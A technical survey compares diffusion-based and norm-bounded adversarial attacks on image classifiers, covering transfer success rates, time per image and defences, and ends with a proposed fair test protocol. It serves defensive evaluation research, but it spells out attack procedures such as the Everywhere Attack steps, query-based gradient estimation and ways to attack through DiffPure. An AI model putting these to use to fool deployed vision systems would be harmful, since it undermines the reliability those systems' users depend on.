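Only people can judge what an image shows, and the result depends most on which images they are given. NatADiff's study used a random sample of its images, and participants saw the target in 7% of cases. Images that look like the target to people are concentrated among those that classifiers assign to the target. If an unseen classifier assigned 10% of all images to the target, most of that 10% could be images in which people see the target too. A study of targeted transfer should therefore show people the images that the unseen classifier assigned to the target, and report how many still show the true class.

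The study should also meet a few other conditions:

- Participants shouldn't know which class the attacker chose. Asking them to name the main object, or to choose from a longer list, avoids suggesting the answer.
- They need to be able to answer "both" and "can't tell". A tiger next to a roll of toilet paper is a different result from a tiger with a faintly papery coat.
- Unsteered images and real photographs should be mixed in. If people fail to recognise 5% of the unsteered tigers, the attack isn't to blame for that 5%.
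- The classes should match those in the transfer test. NatADiff's study covered only easy classes, but classifiers tend to do worse on generated images of specific ones. Researchers could show participants reference photographs of unfamiliar breeds, or recompute the victim's success rate on the easy classes alone.
- Several people should label each image, and the paper should report both the number of images and the number of answers. AdvDiff's study of handwritten digits reports flips out of 1,000, but this appears to mean 20 people judging the same 50 images per attack.

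A study has to ask people separately what a picture shows and whether it looks natural. People may recognise a tiger immediately and still notice that something is wrong with it. A picture may also look completely natural but show the wrong object, such as toilet paper when the attacker needed a tiger.

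## Comparison with norm-bounded attacks in transfer, cost and resistance to defences

AdvDiff and NatADiff have both been compared with PGD and AutoAttack, two norm-bounded attacks. The diffusion attacks mostly transfer better in these tests, but PGD and AutoAttack are designed to fool a network whose gradients the attacker has. Neither comparison includes norm-bounded attacks designed for transfer, which transfer much better than PGD and AutoAttack.

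### PGD and AutoAttack

PGD, the projected gradient descent that AdvDiffuser also uses, repeats a single update:

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi_B\big(x_k+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x_k,y)\big).$$

$L$ is the surrogate's loss for the true class $y$, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi_B$ pulls any pixel that has changed by more than $B$ back to the limit. With a limit of 8 and a step of 2, a pixel that starts at 120 can reach 128 in four steps but go no higher. AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, including two improved versions of PGD and a random search that needs no gradients. Researchers usually use it to measure how robust a network is when the attacker has full access to it.

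Collins and colleagues tested both attacks alongside NatADiff. The table gives the average misclassification rate on the eight networks other than the surrogate.

| Attack | From ResNet-50 | From Inception-v3 | From ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean photographs) | 5.7% | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| PGD | 7.3% | 6.6% | 6.4% |
| AutoAttack | 8.2% | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| DiffAttack | 41.6% | 27.1% | 20.6% |
| ACA | 49.6% | 50.3% | 50.3% |

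PGD and AutoAttack fool the surrogate at least 96% of the time but raise other networks' error rates by only one to three percentage points. DiffAttack and ACA transfer far better.

ACA's average hardly changes with the surrogate, while DiffAttack's halves when the surrogate changes from ResNet-50 to ViT-H. This supports the suspicion that ACA changes some pictures so much that any classifier is prone to misclassify them. However, Pan and colleagues found a large difference between surrogates.

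Dai and colleagues got a more mixed result with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a pixel limit of 8. AutoAttack caused errors on 32.5% of images for ResNet-152 and 38.6% for Inception-v3, compared with 20.5% and 14.9% for targeted AdvDiff. AdvDiff did better on ViT-B, causing errors on 17.8% of images compared with 9.3% for AutoAttack.

The AdvDiff paper cautions that its attack can't be clearly compared with norm-bounded attacks, because they start from an existing image and AdvDiff doesn't. To make the comparison fairer, the paper starts AutoAttack from unattacked images made by the same diffusion model. This also gives a rough control for AdvDiff. ViT-B misclassified only 9.3% of these images after AutoAttack, so its error rate on the unattacked images was probably no higher. At least 8.5 points of AdvDiff's 17.8% on ViT-B, or nearly half, therefore seem to come from the attack.

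AutoAttack's results differ widely between the two papers. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it made ResNet-152 misclassify 10.0% of images in Collins and colleagues' tests and 32.5% in Dai and colleagues'. The papers used different source images, different pretrained weights and possibly different pixel limits, and any of these could affect the results more than the choice between a diffusion attack and a norm-bounded one.

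Neither comparison includes a norm-bounded attack designed for transfer. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, the untargeted OPS attack from ResNet-50, with a pixel limit of 16, had success rates of 98.8% on VGG-16 and 90.6% on a vision transformer. No diffusion attack in NatADiff's main tests exceeded 76% on any unseen network. The two studies used different victim networks and photographs, but on these figures a pixel limit does not stop an attack from causing errors.

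### The logit loss

For a chosen class $t$, the obvious loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p_t$. With $\ell_j$ for the logit (raw score) of class $j$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_x(-\log p_t)=-(1-p_t)\,\nabla_x\ell_t+\sum_{j\neq t}p_j\,\nabla_x\ell_j.$$

Every weight on the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as the surrogate's confidence in the target rises, as with AdvDiff's guidance. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration and Truncated Feature* (2024) attributes cross-entropy's poor targeted transfer to this vanishing gradient. The logit loss is $-\ell_t$, so the weight on $\nabla_x\ell_t$ is always 1.

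The size of the gradient matters even when the update uses only a sign, because many transfer attacks use momentum. They add each new gradient to the sum of the earlier ones and take the sign of the total. Suppose a pixel's total is 5 and the surrogate now gives the target class a probability of 0.99. With cross-entropy, if each new gradient is −0.01, reversing the pixel's direction would take more than 500 steps, compared with six for the logit loss, whose gradients are −1.

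Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the loss function in *Everywhere Attack*. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, attacks using cross-entropy reached the target on an average of 21.1% of images across four unseen networks, compared with 38.6% for attacks using the logit loss. It would be easy to test the gradient of the target's logit in AdvDiff.

The logit loss raises the target's score without lowering any other, so a rival class's score can rise too. One alternative divides all the logits by a constant before computing cross-entropy. If the target's logit is 6.9 higher than that of its only rival, the target's probability is 0.999 and the gradient has almost vanished. Dividing by 5 reduces the difference to 1.38 and the probability to about 0.80, which leaves a useful gradient that raises the target's logit and lowers the rival's.

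### Everywhere Attack

Zeng and colleagues noticed that different networks rely on different parts of a picture to identify the target class. They attacked a photograph to make VGG-16 classify it as a marmoset, and the attack succeeded, with VGG-16 relying on the lower part of a flower crown. The attack did not transfer to ResNet-50, which relied on the lower right of the picture, where the attack had added nothing useful.

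Their solution is to put the target everywhere. One step goes as follows:

1. Randomly resize and pad the current image, so that the attack doesn't depend on exact pixel positions.
2. Divide the image into a 4 × 4 grid and pick nine blocks at random.
3. Make nine more images, each showing one of these blocks on a plain background.
4. Run all ten images through the surrogate with the same target and compute the gradient.
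5. Smooth the gradient, add it to the momentum, and move each pixel by 2 in the direction of the sign, up to a total change of 16.

The attack repeats this 200 times. Each block alone has to make the surrogate predict "marmoset". With cross-entropy loss, the share of ResNet-50's attention area that overlapped the surrogate's rose from 0.38 to 0.65. TGAF's masking has a similar purpose.

The scheme can be added to other attacks. The best combination uses clean feature mixup (CFM), which mixes features from other images into the surrogate's internal layers, so that the target's features have to be strong enough to survive the interference. These are the targeted success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and randomly chosen targets:

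| Attack | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Swin transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 3.9% | 44.9% | 30.5% | 5.2% |
| Logit loss | 9.1% | 70.0% | 61.9% | 13.4% |
| Logit loss, everywhere | 22.3% | 78.5% | 69.3% | 28.8% |
| CFM, everywhere | 55.3% | 87.7% | 81.9% | 54.2% |

The surrogate makes a large difference. The last attack averages 69.8% from ResNet-50 but only about 26% from VGG-16 and 27% from Inception-v3. When Zeng and colleagues always targeted the class least likely for the photograph, the average from ResNet-50 fell to 59.1%.

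Some surrogates had also received light adversarial training, which makes a network's gradients look more like real objects. With a ResNet-50 trained this way, the best attack made Swin assign the target class to 60.2% of images. On Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, it succeeded on 47 of 100 images. That test was lenient, since the target could appear anywhere in the list of labels and similar classes counted as the same.

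Another experiment started from a plain grey image and used the hardened network's gradients to create a perturbation for "chickadee". The result contained a recognisable bird, and the everywhere version contained at least four smaller ones. A classifier can therefore supply visible features of the target without a generative model, which weakens a main argument for using a diffusion prior.

### Competing gradients

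*Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Inverse Target Gradient Competition* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also makes the attack work against interference. Its method, ITDS, builds an untargeted and a targeted adversarial image side by side. A second component, spatial distance stretching, can be added to other attacks. Adding it to CFM with randomly resized inputs raised the average targeted success rate from 46.0% to 53.7%.

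Li and colleagues' appendix gives targeted success rates on eleven unseen networks. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and random resizing, ITDS averages 61.7%. It reaches 95.6% on ResNet-101, which is closely related to the surrogate, but only 44.4% on a vision transformer and 23.6% on DeiT. An enhanced version of BSR, an attack that shuffles and rotates image blocks, averages 58.6% but does better than ITDS on seven of the eleven networks. ITDS has the higher average because it leads by a wide margin on the other four. Its average again depends on the surrogate, and is only 20.9% with VGG-16.

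Combining ITDS with SIA, another attack that transforms parts of the image, gives the highest targeted success rates in the appendix. VGG-16 classified 95.4% of the images crafted on ResNet-50 as the chosen class, compared with 71.7% for the vision transformer and 60.4% for PiT, another transformer.

The images have a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 24.8 decibels, which means a typical change of 14.7 per pixel. The limit must be at least that large, which is consistent with the usual 16. The images' LPIPS distance from the originals is about 0.36, nearly as large as the 0.38 that Pan and colleagues measured for ACA, although Li and colleagues call the images imperceptible to the human eye.

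### Current targeted success rates

Recent norm-bounded attacks give fairly similar results when they use ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

| Attack | Tested by | VGG-16 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | Wang, Ge and colleagues | 80.5% | 41.5% (ViT) |
| CFM, everywhere | Zeng and colleagues | 81.9% | 54.2% (Swin) |
| ITDS with random resizing | Li and colleagues | 79.3% | 44.4% (ViT) |
| ITDS with SIA | Li and colleagues | 95.4% | 71.7% (ViT) |

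DiffAttack, the only attack without a pixel limit that has a comparable figure, never exceeded 6.3% success on an unseen network. Its surrogate was VGG-19, and VGG networks are also poor surrogates for norm-bounded attacks, but the gap is still large. The published evidence clearly favours norm-bounded attacks for making an unseen network report a chosen class.

Diffusion models can still be useful for targeted transfer. With Inception-v3 as the source model and the same limit, Dual-Flow averages 74% success and the everywhere version of CFM averages 27%, though they were tested on partly different sets of networks. Dual-Flow also needs training first, and its test covered only eight target classes.

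Comparing success rates between papers is risky because even the same attack can score very differently. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, BSR from ResNet-50 reached the target on 27.2% of images for VGG-16 and 4.4% for a vision transformer. In Li and colleagues' tests, the rates were 88.6% and 18.1%. Differences in the loss, the pretrained weights or the photographs could explain the gap. A diffusion attack that scored 50% on VGG-16 would seem much stronger than BSR if compared with the first result, but much weaker if compared with the second.

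### Time per image

Collins and colleagues timed the attacks on one type of graphics card:

| Attack | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| PGD | 0.3 |
| AutoAttack | 0.7 |
| Plain classifier guidance | 13.5 |
| DiffAttack | 14.2 |
| ACA | 96.8 |
| NatADiff | 103.1 |

At these speeds, 2,000 images take ten minutes with PGD and about 57 hours with NatADiff. Dai and colleagues measured 9.2 seconds for AdvDiff, 28.2 for DiffAttack and 38.6 for AdvDiffuser, so hardware and settings can change these times by a factor of two.

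PGD's 0.3 seconds is also a misleading baseline here, because norm-bounded attacks designed for transfer need much more computation. Li and colleagues report 5.7 seconds per image for ITDS and 7.2 for SIA, on an older GPU but processing eight images at a time. NatADiff takes about 18 times as long as ITDS.

The time gap is probably larger if only images classified as the target count. ITDS takes about 13 seconds per success on the vision transformer. With random targets and ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ViT-H misclassified 36.8% of NatADiff's images, so each success would take at least 280 seconds even if every misclassified image were assigned to the target class. ViT-H is a stronger network than the one ITDS attacked, which may explain part of the difference.

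An attacker who needs one image won't mind waiting two minutes, but the time matters more for defenders who want to train on such images. Generating one NatADiff image for each of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training photographs would take a single GPU more than four years.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training exposes a network to attacks while it learns. With $\theta$ for its weights, it solves

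$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le B}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

PGD usually approximates the inner maximum, and the network then learns to label the attacked image correctly. This training directly protects only against changes within the limit $B$, and a new texture or a different background can far exceed that limit.

In Collins and colleagues' tests of transfer from ResNet-50, an adversarially trained ResNet misclassified 55.3% of NatADiff's images, compared with 56.5% for the ordinary ResNet-152. For DiffAttack the rates were 35.3% and 52.5%, so adversarial training may help against attacks that, like DiffAttack, make smaller changes to the image. PGD's transferred images barely affected either network, so there was little for the defence to prevent. The adversarially trained networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones on clean photographs.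 Strong adversarial training usually lowers that accuracy, so these networks may be only lightly protected.

Dai and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and report success rates of 92.4% for AdvDiff and 56.2% for AutoAttack. Across eight defences, AdvDiff averages 36.8% and AutoAttack 30.7%, but AutoAttack did better against three of them: one that randomly resizes and pads the image, one that reduces the number of colour levels, and one that uses a trained denoiser. Part of AdvDiff's lead comes from AdvProp, a network that misclassified at least 69.6% of every attack's images. Without it, AdvDiff averages 29.3% and AutoAttack 25.1%. The version of AdvDiff that pushes away from the true class averages 69%, but its images are of lower quality.

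### Image transforms and DiffPure

A simpler defence averages the classifier's predictions over cropped, rotated and greyscale copies of the image. DiffPure uses a diffusion model to clean the image before classification:

1. Add a moderate amount of random noise to the image, as in diffusion training.
2. Denoise the result with a pretrained diffusion model.
3. Classify the restored image.

If $\delta$ is the adversarial change to a photograph $x$, the noisy image in step 1 is

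$$x_t=\alpha_t x+\alpha_t\delta+\sigma_t\epsilon.$$

On a scale from −1 to 1, a change of 16 grey levels is about 0.125. With $\alpha_t=0.9$ and $\sigma_t=0.44$, DiffPure shrinks this change to about 0.11 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.44. The diffusion model then restores features that are likely in a photograph, which include the goldfish but usually not the faint pattern. DiffPure therefore relies on the same kind of prior as the attacks.

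The noise must be strong enough to hide the adversarial pattern, but too much noise also hides the details that distinguish one breed of dog from another. The diffusion model then fills in those details and can produce a realistic picture of the wrong breed.

Collins and colleagues tested both defences on images made with ResNet-50. The table gives misclassification rates for ResNet-50 and average rates for the other eight networks.

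| Attack | ResNet-50: no defence | Transforms | DiffPure | Other eight: no defence | Transforms | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.4% | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.3% | 6.8% | 22.4% |
| AutoAttack | 100% | 79.4% | 23.5% | 8.2% | 7.4% | 23.6% |
| DiffAttack | 92.5% | 73.9% | 45.9% | 41.6% | 42.8% | 40.1% |
| ACA | 78.8% | 64.2% | 60.8% | 49.6% | 50.6% | 56.8% |
| NatADiff, random targets | 96.9% | 85.7% | 56.3% | 51.8% | 51.4% | 51.6% |

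Transforms prevent most of PGD's attacks on ResNet-50 from succeeding but have little effect on NatADiff. However, NatADiff optimises its images over similar transforms, which in effect optimises them against this defence, and PGD could do the same. AutoAttack is also norm-bounded and still succeeded on 79.4% of images despite the transforms, so resistance to transforms isn't specific to attacks without a pixel limit.

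DiffPure raised the other eight networks' error rate on PGD's images from 7.3% to 22.4%. Since these networks had classified the PGD images almost as accurately as clean photographs, most of the extra errors must come from DiffPure. Collins and colleagues agree that DiffPure sometimes fails to recover the original picture. There is no result for clean photographs after DiffPure, but the PGD and AutoAttack rows suggest an error rate of roughly 20%.

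On this reading, DiffPure removed almost all of PGD's effect on ResNet-50, because the remaining 21.9% success rate is no higher than the rate on networks that PGD never fooled. NatADiff's rate on ResNet-50 fell by about 40 points, to near the average for the other networks, so much of its success on the surrogate came from a pattern that DiffPure can remove. The remaining success rate includes the effects of visible changes, mistakes that the classifiers would make on unsteered images, and damage from DiffPure.

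The effect was largest for Natural Color Fool, the attack that recolours photographs. Its average on the other eight networks rose from 30.0% to 56.9%. Collins and colleagues suggest that the unusual colours make the noisy images improbable under the diffusion model, which then fails to restore them.

These results count any misclassification as a successful attack, so they may badly misrepresent how well the defences prevent targeted attacks. When DiffPure turns one breed of dog into another, the error counts as a success even if the attacker's target was "barometer". The defence could raise the misclassification rate and still reduce the targeted success rate to almost zero.

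The tests also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the defence. An attacker who does can run each candidate image through DiffPure and include its denoising steps in the gradient. DiffAttack and IDATA already backpropagate through denoising steps, and a norm-bounded attack could do the same.

### Querying the victim

An attacker who can query the victim doesn't have to rely on transfer. If the victim returns class probabilities, the attacker can change the image slightly in a random direction $u$, first forwards and then backwards, and estimate how the target's probability responds:

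$$\hat g=\frac{\log p(t\mid x+hu)-\log p(t\mid x-hu)}{2h}\,u.$$

Averaging over many directions approximates the victim's gradient, so a mismatch with the surrogate no longer matters, but this requires many queries. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, while its latent code in Stable Diffusion has only 3,136, so searching the code could take far fewer queries. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* instead uses surrogates to guide the search when the victim returns only a label. The mismatch between the surrogate's and victim's boundaries affects images from a diffusion model just as much, because making a picture more natural doesn't move the victim's boundary.

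### A fair test

A fair test would run a diffusion attack and a strong norm-bounded attack, such as ITDS with SIA, under the same conditions:

- Both attacks start from the same images. For AdvDiff and NatADiff, the norm-bounded attack can start from the unsteered picture made with the same prompt and noise. Attacks on photographs can share the photographs.
- Every victim classifies the starting images correctly. Li and colleagues selected 2,000 such photographs, with an average confidence above 90%. Fewer than 400 images from the usual set of 1,000 met their criteria.
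- A random draw assigns each image a target, and both attacks use it. Similarity targeting would make the task easier.
- The surrogates and victims have the same pretrained weights in every run. The victims include convolutional networks, transformers and at least one strongly hardened network. Because the surrogate matters so much, the test should repeat everything with a second one.
- Both attacks get the same time on the same hardware and the same number of retries. In the time NatADiff takes for one image, a norm-bounded attack could run many more steps or use several surrogates.
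- The finished images from both attacks go through the same human study, under the conditions already described.

The main result should be $V$, the rate that counts only target hits in which people still see the true class, minus its value for unattacked images. With 1,000 images, rates of 10% and 14% would differ by almost three standard errors. The labelling is manageable because people need to label only the attacked images that at least one victim classifies as the target. If there are 150 of these and five people label each one, they would give 750 answers, plus some for unattacked images.

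The test should also vary the strength of each attack, using pixel limits of 4, 8 and 16 for the norm-bounded attack and several guidance strengths for the diffusion attack. One can then compare how often the two attacks succeed at settings where people find their images equally natural. If the diffusion attack succeeds more often at those settings, its prior is useful even if a norm-bounded attack with a limit of 16 has a higher success rate overall.
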